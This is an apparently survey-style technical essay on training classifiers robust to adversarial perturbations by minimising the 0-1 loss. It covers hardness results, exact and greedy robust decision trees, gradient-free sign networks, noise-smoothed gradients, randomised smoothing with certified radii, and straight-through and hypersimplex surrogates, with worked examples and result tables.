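For a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, d^(1/ε²) is about 10³⁵⁴³. Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, that no algorithm that outputs a linear classifier can be much faster against an ℓ∞ attacker when the reduction in the budget is small. They cite a proof that learning slightly more complex classifiers, with quadratic boundaries, is hard even if some classifier in the class makes no adversarial errors.

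The problem is harder still for neural networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example near a given input is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed example is easy to check. Deciding whether any allowed parameters would make the network robust on that one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, and would probably stay hard even if we could solve every NP problem instantly. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, whereas a defender needs parameters that withstand every perturbation. Without limits on the parameters, the answer would always be yes, because "robust" here means only that the prediction doesn't change, which is true of any constant classifier.

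Replacing the 0-1 loss with a smooth surrogate gives gradient descent a gradient to follow, but finding the worst perturbation is still hard. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that this problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks with ordinary training losses too.

These theorems all concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi's proof uses networks constructed to compute logical formulas, and they leave open how hard the problem is for the networks and data that people use. Their experiments suggest that attacks, at least, are much easier in practice. On small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they measured the exact distance from each image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Seven standard attacks combined overestimated it by only 2% to 5% on average.

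According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), the NP-hardness results for linear classifiers apply only to algorithms that must output a linear classifier. For algorithms that may output something else, the evidence of hardness rests on stronger assumptions, such as those used in cryptography. NP-hardness also does not rule out exact solutions to small problems, which solvers can sometimes find by searching without gradients.

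## Can the 0-1 loss be minimised without gradients?

The 0-1 loss can be minimised without gradients for shallow decision trees. A solver can find the tree with the lowest adversarial 0-1 loss on the training data and prove that no tree of the same depth does better. For neural networks, gradient-free search has only worked on small ones, and it doesn't guarantee finding the best parameters. The evidence that the resulting networks are robust comes mostly from tests against weak attacks.

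### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether feature 3 is at most 0.4. Each test is a node that sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a labelled leaf. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path.

Vos and Verwer call their training method ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees). An attacker can choose from infinitely many perturbations, but the prediction depends only on which leaf the perturbed point lands in. An ℓ∞ attacker can move a point anywhere in a box around it, and each leaf also covers a box, so the point can reach exactly those leaves whose boxes overlap its own. Its adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 if any of these leaves has the wrong label. The min-max problem therefore becomes a single minimisation:

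*minimise over trees the number of training points that can reach a leaf with the wrong label*

ROCT writes this as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The main variables are:

- a_jm is 1 if node m asks about feature j, and 0 otherwise.
- b_m is the threshold of node m.
- c_t is the label of leaf t.
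- left_im and right_im are 1 if the attacker can send training point i left or right at node m.
- e_i is 1 if the attacker can cause an error on point i.

The program minimises the sum of the e_i under four constraints, where x is the value of point i on the feature that node m asks about:

1. Each node asks about one feature, so the a_jm of a node add up to 1.
2. If x − ε ≤ b_m, then left_im = 1.
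3. If x + ε > b_m, then right_im = 1.
4. If point i can take every turn on the path to leaf t, and c_t is not the label of point i, then e_i = 1.

The constraints only force variables up to 1, and the minimisation keeps e_i at 0 unless a constraint forces it to 1. The solver doesn't need to run an attack, because constraints 2 and 3 already cover everything the attacker can do.

For the four-point example with ε = 0.5, take a tree with one node, a threshold of 0, a minus leaf on the left and a plus leaf on the right:

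| Point | x − ε | x + ε | Leaves it can reach | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (minus) | −2.5 | −1.5 | minus | 0 |
| −0.6 (minus) | −1.1 | −0.1 | minus | 0 |
| 0.2 (plus) | −0.3 | 0.7 | minus and plus | 1 |
| 2 (plus) | 1.5 | 2.5 | plus | 0 |

The sum is 1. With a threshold of −0.2, the sum would be 2, because the point −0.6 could move to −0.1, which is above the threshold, and also reach the plus leaf. No tree of any depth has a sum of 0, because the points −0.6 and 0.2 conflict.

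### How well exact trees do

Vos and Verwer tested ROCT on eight tabular data sets, each at three budgets that they chose using their matching bound on adversarial accuracy. They compared six versions of ROCT with two greedy methods, GROOT and TREANT, which choose one split at a time. Every method had 30 minutes per tree. The best version of ROCT, which started from a GROOT tree and improved it, averaged 73.5% adversarial accuracy on new data. The averages of all eight methods ranged from 69.2% to 73.5%, with standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points.

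The differences are small partly because the greedy trees were already good. A solver proved the optimum for some of the trees within two hours. In all but one of these cases, GROOT's adversarial accuracy on the training data was at least 92% of the optimum, and in the other it was about 87%.

Greedy methods can still fail badly, for example when the data form four clusters at the corners of a square, with plus at two opposite corners and minus at the other two. Any single split through the middle leaves both labels equally common on each side, so it doesn't improve a greedy method's score, even though two levels of splits classify everything correctly. On data of this kind, GROOT and TREANT found no good tree, while ROCT found the optimal one.

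Running time is the main limit. The program's size is proportional to the number of training points and doubles with each level of the tree, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with its size. Vos and Verwer could prove optimality only up to depth 2 for most data sets and up to depth 4 for some. They recommend ROCT for data sets with up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

A later exact method, RobTree, is up to a hundred times faster than ROCT for trees of depth 2. Demirören (2025), in *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, replaces the general solver with a specialised search that skips many thresholds:

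- ROCT considers thresholds at x − ε and x + ε for every point, but Demirören proved that x + ε is enough (plus one threshold that sends every point right). For the four points, this leaves −1.5, −0.1, 0.7 and 2.5.
- Moving a threshold up to the next candidate can remove at most one error. If the best tree so far makes 10 errors and the current threshold leads to at least 25, the search can skip the next 15 thresholds.

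The thesis also explains why the fastest methods for ordinary trees don't work when there is an attacker. Those methods optimise a node's left and right subtrees separately and reuse the results, which is possible because each point goes to only one side. An attacker can move a point near the threshold into either subtree, and a wrong label in either one counts as an error, so the search has to consider them together.

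The hard part of fitting a decision tree is choosing the splits. Vos and Verwer (2022) showed in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* that once the splits are fixed, an algorithm can find the best labels for all the leaves in polynomial time. Relabelling improved adversarial accuracy in their tests on 10 data sets.

### Greedy trees on the adversarial 0-1 loss

Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, gave up the guarantee of an optimal tree but kept the adversarial 0-1 loss. Their method grows a tree from a single leaf. To split a leaf, it goes through these steps:

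1. Set aside every point that can already reach a wrong label in some other leaf, since no split of this leaf can rescue it.
2. For every feature, sort the candidate thresholds, which are x − ε, x and x + ε for each point that can reach the leaf.
3. At each threshold, try all four ways to label the two new leaves and count the errors in the whole tree.
4. Make the best split if it lowers the adversarial 0-1 loss, and otherwise leave the leaf as it is.

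The 0-1 loss takes less computation than a smooth loss here. Only a few counts change by one from one threshold to the next, so updating the loss takes a fixed amount of time, and the total time for one split grows as n log n for n training points. With a smooth loss, the method would have to run gradient descent at every threshold to find the best leaf values.

GROOT is about as fast, but it chooses splits using an adversarial version of Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the labels in a leaf are. Guo and colleagues proved that this amounts to minimising a lower bound on an adversarial loss, which doesn't guarantee that the loss itself is low. On some data sets, GROOT's adversarial error on the training data rose as the tree grew.

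Over 18 two-class data sets, the average adversarial accuracy on new data was 78.0% for the method of Guo and colleagues, 73.4% for ROCT, 72.3% for GROOT and 29.2% for an ordinary decision tree. ROCT was limited to depth 4 and 30 minutes, while the new method had no depth limit. A few of the data sets show how much that matters:

| Data set | Points | Features | Guo and colleagues | ROCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
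| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 87.65% | 87.35% |
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 4 | 65.77% | 65.39% |
| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | 74.04% | 48.13% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 13,866 | 784 | 89.54% | 78.42% |

The fast greedy method and ROCT perform almost equally well on the small data sets, where ROCT's exact solver can realistically get close to the optimum. On larger ones, the greedy method does better than ROCT, which runs out of time. The greedy method would still fail on the four clusters if they were perfectly balanced, because no first split would lower the loss, so it would stop at a single leaf.

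Trees can classify images, but their adversarial accuracy is low. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, trained large weighted combinations of trees on an upper bound of a smooth adversarial loss. Their adversarial accuracy on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 was 25.3% at the usual perturbation size of 8/255, about a third of what the most robust network reaches.

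### Coordinate descent for linear models and small networks

Coordinate descent changes one parameter at a time and keeps changes that lower the loss, so it needs the value of the loss but not its gradient. Xie, Xue and Roshan, in *Stochastic coordinate descent for 01 loss and its sensitivity to adversarial attacks*, applied it to linear classifiers, which predict the positive class when a weighted sum of the inputs is above a threshold. On 52 tabular data sets, the average error was 13.5%, compared with 13.2% for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier trained with a smoother loss.

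Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, extended the method to a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs only its sign, +1 or −1. An output unit then takes the sign of a weighted sum of these 20 values. The training works as follows:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Draw a random 75% of the training images from each class.
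3. Pick 128 weights of the output unit at random. Change each one by 0.17 in turn, find the best threshold for the changed unit, and count the errors.
4. Keep the change that lowers the loss most.
5. Do the same for one randomly chosen hidden unit.
6. Compute the loss on all the training images and accept the changes if it has improved.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 1,000 rounds.
8. Train 100 networks from different random starts and predict by majority vote.

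In step 3, the algorithm finds the best threshold by sorting the images by their weighted sums and testing the midpoints between neighbours. A small change to one weight barely changes the order, so Xie and colleagues tested only the positions within ten places of the previous threshold. The change must still be large enough to move the boundary past at least one data point, because otherwise the loss stays the same.

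The search can still get stuck where no single change lowers the loss but a combination would. Drawing a new batch of images in each round changes the loss slightly and often lets the search continue, but does not guarantee that it reaches the optimum.

This procedure minimises the ordinary 0-1 loss, which doesn't favour a boundary that stays ε away from the data, just as clean accuracy didn't distinguish between thresholds in the four-point example. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) found in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* that on easily separated data the search stops as soon as the loss reaches 0, often with the boundary right next to one class.

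Xue and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training on linear models. In each of 100 rounds, they pushed a random 10% of the training points towards the boundary, added these to the data and trained again. This made the linear models more robust in their tests. Counting adversarial errors in the threshold search itself would be more direct, since the worst attack on a linear model has a simple formula. They did not use adversarial training on the sign network because they had no good way to compute its adversarial examples.

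### Are the sign networks robust?

Xue and colleagues tested the networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and cars in the usual numbering) with a substitute-model attack, in which the attacker sees only the labels that the target network predicts. The attacker uses the target to label 200 images, trains a substitute network on them with cross-entropy loss, perturbs images along the substitute's gradient, and uses the target to label the results. After 20 rounds, the attacker uses the substitute's adversarial examples against the target.

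At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.125, about four times the usual 8/255, the sign network labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly. A cross-entropy network of the same size scored near 0%, as did a binarised network, which also has sign units but learns by gradient descent with an approximate slope. Xue and colleagues conclude that 0-1 loss networks could defend better against attacks of this kind.

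However, 40% is a poor score for a task with two equally common classes. A program that always answered "airplane" would have an adversarial accuracy of 50% at any budget. The attack is also weak, because it relies on two different networks making the same mistakes.

In *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020), the same group also attacked models whose parameters the attacker knows. The table gives the accuracy of single models, without voting, on the same two classes at a budget of 0.0625:

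| Attack computed for | Linear model, 0-1 loss | Sign network, 0-1 loss | Linear SVM | Cross-entropy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.1% | 84.2% | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| The linear SVM | 41.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| The cross-entropy network | 43.5% | 63.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| The model itself | 0.8% | 66.9% | 0% | 0.4% |

The linear 0-1 loss model has an adversarial accuracy of 0.8%, about the same as the SVM's, when attacked with the exact worst perturbation for a linear model (last row). Its accuracy stays above 40% against attacks computed for other models because its boundary points in a different direction. Xue and colleagues suggest that outliers cause this difference in direction, because a badly misclassified image pulls the SVM's boundary towards it but counts as only one error under the 0-1 loss.

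Nobody has a formula for the worst perturbation of the sign network. Xue and colleagues shifted each image against the weights of one hidden unit at a time and kept the first shift that caused an error. The network's accuracy under this attack was 66.9%, higher than the 63.7% under the attack computed for the cross-entropy network. On MNIST the difference was larger, 69.5% against 42.3%. An attacker who knows the parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the hidden-unit attack must be missing many errors. They acknowledge that it may not be the strongest attack.

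A defence can look better than it is when attacks on it fail for lack of useful gradients, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and developed attacks that get around them. One cause is what *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls shattered gradients, where part of the defence isn't differentiable. A sign unit, for example, isn't differentiable at its jump and has a slope of 0 everywhere else. The adversarial examples still exist, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong warning sign when attacks without access to the parameters succeed and attacks with access fail.

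A network that shows no signs of obfuscated gradients isn't necessarily robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five signs researchers usually check for don't cover every case.

Some attacks need neither gradients nor a substitute model. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the target misclassifies and moves it towards the original image while keeping the prediction wrong. Xue and colleagues ran it on five images. On four of them, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation it found averaged 0.14 for the sign network and 0.063 for the cross-entropy network. On the fifth, it found 0.16 and 0.03. This is some evidence of real robustness, but five images is a very small sample, and these attacks can overestimate but not underestimate the distance to the nearest error. On the fifth image, for example, another attack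 of the same type had found nothing closer than 0.58.

An exact check looks feasible for a single network of this size. Its 20 hidden units allow only about a million combinations of signs, and a mixed-integer solver could determine whether the attacker can produce one that gives the wrong label. Until someone runs this check, the best estimate is that the sign network's adversarial accuracy at 0.0625 is at most 63.7%, and perhaps well below that.

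### Why coordinate descent doesn't scale

Coordinate descent gets little information from each pass through the data. It has to recount the errors each time it tries changing a weight, while gradient descent gets the slope for all the weights from one forward and one backward pass. The sign network has about 61,000 weights, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. Trying one change to each weight of a ResNet-18 would take about 11 million recounts, and most of these changes would leave the 0-1 loss on a batch unchanged.

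Training is already slow for the small network. In *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, 32 training runs on the two CIFAR-10 classes took 2.57 hours, or about 5 minutes each, while a cross-entropy network of the same size took about 36 seconds. The repeated runs are necessary because single runs are much less accurate. On all ten classes without any attack, Xue and colleagues report 34.3% accuracy for a single run and 46.4% for a vote of 32 runs. Ordinary networks with convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, exceed 95%. Xue and colleagues leave such layers to future work.

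Minimising the adversarial 0-1 loss this way would be even slower, because each recount of the errors would require a new attack on every image. Attacks on sign networks miss many of the errors if they are fast enough to be repeated this often.

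## Can useful gradients be made for the 0-1 loss?

Useful gradients can be made for the 0-1 loss, but every known method changes what training minimises. Adding noise to the parameters gives the gradient of the average loss over many slightly different networks. Adding noise to the input creates a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image, and training improves that classifier's guaranteed robustness. Writing in a derivative by hand takes the least computation, but in a deep network the resulting gradient can point in the wrong direction. Of the three methods, input noise has the strongest results against an attacker on photographs, although the networks that achieved them were trained with cross-entropy.

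### Adding noise to the parameters

The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, but its average over a range of parameter values is not. Let L(θ) be the average adversarial 0-1 loss on the training data, and let u be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each parameter. The smoothed loss is

*F(θ) = average over u of L(θ + σu)*

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To differentiate F, consider the noisy parameters s = θ + σu. A change in θ doesn't affect the loss at any given s, only how likely that s is. The probability density of s is proportional to exp(−‖s − θ‖²/(2σ²)). Its derivative with respect to θ is the density times (s − θ)/σ², which equals the density times u/σ. Therefore

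*gradient of F = average over u of L(θ + σu) × u / σ*

This formula never differentiates L, so L's jumps don't matter. Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026), in *From Cursed to Competitive*, note that it holds whether or not the original function is differentiable. Statisticians call it a score-function estimator because "score" is their name for the derivative of a log density, here u/σ.

In the four-point example, thresholds from −0.3 up to −0.1 cause two errors, and the ranges on either side cause only one. Suppose the threshold is t = −0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows four possible draws, with L as the number of errors.

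| u | Noisy threshold | Errors | Errors × u / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.35 | 1 | −10 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 2 | 20 |
| −2 | −0.45 | 1 | −20 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 1 | 20 |

Over all possible draws, the last column averages about 2.2, which we can check from the jumps. If t increases slightly, some noisy thresholds pass −0.3 and enter the bad interval, at a rate of 3.5 (the density of the noisy threshold at −0.3). Others pass −0.1 and leave it, at a rate of 1.3. The difference is the slope of 2.2. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 then moves the threshold to about −0.36, where the adversarial accuracy is 3/4. In the middle of the interval, at −0.2, the two rates are equal, so the slope is 0, but this is a peak of F, so the randomness of the estimate soon moves the threshold off it.

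F is the average adversarial error of randomly perturbed networks when the attacker knows each network's parameters. At least one of those networks must have an error no higher than the average, so a low F guarantees that parameters with a low adversarial error exist.

However, F and L can have their minima in different places. Suppose that thresholds in a range 0.02 wide cause no errors, thresholds on both sides of it cause two, and thresholds in a wide range further away cause one. With σ = 0.1, most noisy thresholds miss the narrow range, so even its centre has an expected 1.84 errors, and minimising F leads to the wide range instead. A smaller σ would avoid this mistake, but it would make the slope even smaller far from the jumps. With σ = 0.1, the slope at t = 2 in the four-point example is already only about 0.000015, although the classifier makes two errors there.

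### The cost of estimating the slope

A single draw at t = −0.25 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 13, compared with a true slope of 2.2. Subtracting the loss at θ − σu from the loss at θ + σu and multiplying the difference by u/(2σ) cuts the standard deviation to 2.5. Averaging this estimate over 100 draws of u cuts it to 0.25.

That is practical for one parameter but not for millions. Each pair measures the slope along only one random direction. If the loss is roughly linear near θ, the squared error of the estimate is about d times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of parameters, so it takes about d pairs to make the error as small as the gradient. For a ResNet-18, that is about 11 million pairs, each with two new attacks on every image in the batch, which takes about as much compute as coordinate descent.

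Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) defend such gradient-free ("zeroth-order") training in *Position*, but they also call it a fundamental bottleneck that the variance grows in proportion to d. They report that recent work mostly uses the method to fine-tune large pretrained models, because it saves memory. Training from scratch has mostly been limited to small networks. When they fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters on three tasks, most zeroth-order methods lost a lot of accuracy unless the prompts made the task resemble the model's original training. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't need such prompts. They argue that researchers have explored the approach too little, and suggest restricting the noise to a small number r of directions. The variance then depends on r instead of d, but the estimate misses any part of the gradient outside those directions.

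Descent can also use very noisy estimates if it takes small steps. According to Farzin and colleagues, the standard theory for smooth convex losses implies that it may need up to d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. They proved that, under stronger conditions, the average path of the parameters converges as fast as ordinary gradient descent, and d only affects how close it gets to the optimum. But each step may need more evaluations, and their main results assume a strongly convex loss. F isn't convex even in the four-point example, where it has a peak between two valleys.

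### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To label x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, many times over, and picks the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

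*R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*

can change g's prediction. Here p_A is the probability of the most common label under the noise, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. R is the certified radius. With two labels, the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), so for σ = 0.5 a label with 60% of the vote has a radius of 0.13, one with 90% has 0.64 and one with 99% has 1.16.

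The proof for two labels has three steps:

1. Suppose f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with probability p. The attacker moves x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Among all classifiers with that p, find the one that gives A to the moved cloud least often. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.
3. This worst classifier gives A to the moved cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). That is above 1/2 whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so A still wins the vote.

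The proof makes no assumptions about f, so the method works for very large networks. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. For a linear classifier, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

The classifier in the four-point example is linear, so the certified radii of the points at t = 0 are their distances from the threshold, which are 2, 0.6, 0.2 and 2. Three of them are at least 0.5, matching the adversarial accuracy of 3/4. Input noise gives the defender a smooth quantity to work with, because each radius changes gradually with t. But the 0-1 loss is still not smooth, because the number of points with a radius of at least 0.5 jumps.

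### How MACER trains the certified radius

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, train the smoothed classifier by increasing its certified radius, with no attacker involved. Their target is the certified 0-1 error, which is 0 if the prediction is right and has a certified radius of at least ε, and 1 otherwise. The true distance to the nearest error is never smaller than the certified radius, so the average certified error is an upper bound on g's adversarial error. They split it into two terms:

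*certified 0-1 error = 1[g is wrong] + 1[g is right, but its certified radius is below ε]*

This is the same kind of split as the one into clean and boundary errors. Each term needs a substitute with a usable slope. For the first, Zhai and colleagues use cross-entropy. For the second, they use a hinge loss on the radius, which applies only to images that g labels correctly:

*λ × max(ε + c − radius, 0), with c > 0 and λ at least 1/c*

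The condition on λ makes the hinge loss at least 1 whenever the radius is below ε, so it is never less than the error it replaces. For example, let ε = 0.5, c = 0.5 and λ = 2. A correctly labelled image with a radius of 0.3 has a hinge loss of 1.4, one with a radius of 0.8 has a loss of 0.4, and the loss reaches 0 at a radius of 1. Training can therefore keep increasing the radius of images like the second, whose certified error is already 0.

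The probability that f gives the right label under noise is a smooth function of the parameters, but training has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. Each copy contributes a vote of 0 or 1, so the estimate has a slope of 0, like the 0-1 loss on a finite training set. Zhai and colleagues solve this by averaging the network's probabilities for each label instead of its votes. A copy with a probability of 0.7 for "cat" then counts as 0.7 of a vote, which changes gradually with the parameters.

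The radius formula still holds for these soft votes. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, for any function h with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average over the noise changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. An attacker can therefore lower the leading label's value and raise the runner-up's by at most that much each, so the leader stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is below R.

On ImageNet, MACER took 39% less training time than adversarial training of a smoothed classifier and reached a larger average certified radius. But its objective differs considerably from the adversarial 0-1 loss of a network, because it replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, the true distance to an error with a lower bound, and both 0-1 terms with surrogates.

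### How much accuracy can smoothing certify?

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to train the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. SmoothAdv trains it on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Diffusion denoising removes most of the noise with a diffusion model (a network that generates images from noise) and then classifies the cleaned image. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on the cases where the denoiser's mistakes do the most harm.

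The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, which is the share classified correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least the stated value. Some rows use different noise levels for different radii, so a row doesn't always describe a single classifier.

| Training method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
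| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

MACER does much better than training on noise alone, so maximizing the certified radius directly helps. SmoothAdv does slightly better than MACER at all four radii. At radius 1.0, the best figure, 46.6%, improves on the 40% in the 2023 comparison by Dai and colleagues, but their ceiling for the CIFAR-10 images at that budget was 100%.

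Progress on ImageNet has been faster. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0, and Hedayatnia and colleagues later certified 74% and 64%. The newer figures come from only 100 test images, so they could easily be off by 5 percentage points or more.

The choice of σ involves a trade-off, which Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured for a single pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion denoising:

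| Noise level σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% |

The 0% comes from sampling. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that the label's true probability is above about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 0.8 in the top row. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed network to choose σ separately for each image. They proved that the guarantee still holds if the chosen σ stays the same throughout the certified region. After fine-tuning, their system certified 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 17.8% at 1.25, so it covers both small and large radii but isn't the best at either.

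All these guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier, so the base network may still be easy to attack when used without the vote. The vote is also slow, as Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify each image with standard smoothing and 23 seconds with their own method. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing because it is slow and because a small share of its certificates, usually below 0.1%, may be wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the usual sampling with an analytic approximation, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast.

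The guarantees also don't transfer well to the most common benchmark, CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Covering that budget takes an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, and at 1.75 the method of Sun and colleagues certifies only 8.8% of images. An ℓ∞ attacker wouldn't necessarily succeed on the other 91%, because an ℓ2 ball of that size also contains many perturbations that the attacker can't make.

### Writing in a derivative by hand

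The straight-through estimator keeps the jump when computing the network's output but uses the derivative of a smoother function when computing gradients. For example, a sign unit still outputs −1 or +1, but the training algorithm treats its slope as 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and as 0 elsewhere.

Applied to the four-point example at t = −0.25, the method gives each jump in the number of errors a slope spread over a distance w on either side. The result depends heavily on w:

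- With w = 0.1, only the jump at −0.3 is close enough to count. The slope is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5, so the threshold moves left and out of the bad interval.
- With w = 0.2, the jumps at −0.3 and −0.1 both count and cancel exactly, so the threshold doesn't move.
- If every jump has a slope of 1 everywhere, the two plus points contribute +1 each and the two minus points −1 each. The total is 0 at every threshold, so training never starts.

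The slope of 5 is also the exact slope of the expected number of errors under uniform parameter noise between −0.1 and 0.1. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) argues that every hand-written derivative corresponds to some kind of random noise in this way. However, parameter noise smooths the loss of the whole network, whereas the straight-through estimator smooths each jump separately and multiplies the results. In a network with many layers of jumps, this product is generally not the gradient of the smoothed loss.

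For an ordinary network, the only jump is in the 0-1 loss itself, and using the estimator to give that loss the derivative of a ramp produces exactly the same updates as training on a ramp-shaped surrogate. The estimator is more useful for jumps inside the network, as in the binarised networks that Xue and colleagues tested, although training through the jumps didn't make those networks robust.

Yang and Aamodt study networks whose weights are rounded to a few values. They find that the straight-through estimator usually works well and takes no more compute than ordinary training, but sometimes gives the wrong direction, for example when weights flip back and forth across a rounding boundary. Their remedy, FOGZO, mixes the straight-through gradient with random parameter noise to choose a direction, measures the real loss a small distance each way along that direction, and scales the step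 by the difference. If the straight-through gradient is misleading, the loss differs little along it, so the step is small.

For deep networks, FOGZO needs only two extra loss evaluations per step. It improved accuracy by 1% to 2% for two ResNets and by 1% to 8% for two small vision transformers. On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, it reached the same loss as pure parameter noise with 796 times less computation. In principle, FOGZO could take its direction from cross-entropy and count adversarial errors on both sides, but Yang and Aamodt didn't test it with an attacker.

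### The hypersimplex loss

Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, smooth the predictions for a whole batch of images at once. Suppose k images in the batch are cats. A hard prediction would give 1 to the k images with the highest cat scores and 0 to the rest. The soft version allows any values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, a set that mathematicians call a hypersimplex. It divides the scores by a temperature τ and finds the nearest point in this set, which amounts to

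*output of image i = (score of image i)/τ − shift, cut off below 0 and above 1*

with the shift chosen so that the outputs add up to k. The loss is half the squared distance between these outputs and the correct values of 0 and 1, added up over all classes.

For example, four images could have cat scores of 2, 0.6, 0.5 and −1, where only the first and third are cats. With τ = 1, the shift is 0.05 and the outputs are 1, 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The gradient lowers the second score and raises the third, as it should. With τ = 0.05, the outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A low temperature brings back the original problem, because the prediction is now hard and the gradient is 0 even though two of the four images are misclassified.

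The loss also differs from the 0-1 loss at any temperature, because it compares each label's score across images instead of comparing the scores of different labels for one image. Suppose a cat image has scores of 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and a dog image has scores of 0 and 4. The cat image has the higher cat score and the dog image has the higher dog score, so with τ = 1 the loss is 0, even though the classifier labels both images "dog".

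Gomez and colleagues compared this loss with cross-entropy on a small convolutional network, with five training runs per setting. These are the clean accuracies:

| Data set and batch size | Cross-entropy | Hypersimplex loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 128 | 88.85% | 89.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8,192 | 85.41% | 86.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 128 | 94.56% | 94.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8,192 | 93.38% | 94.15% |

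The hypersimplex loss did better at all seven batch sizes on both data sets, and 13 of the 14 differences were statistically significant at the 10% level. The gains are small and grow with the batch size. They are evidence only about clean accuracy, because the experiments had no attacker. Adding one would be awkward because changing one image shifts the outputs of others in the batch, so the attacker could not maximise this loss for each image separately.

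### Yes-or-no rewards for language models

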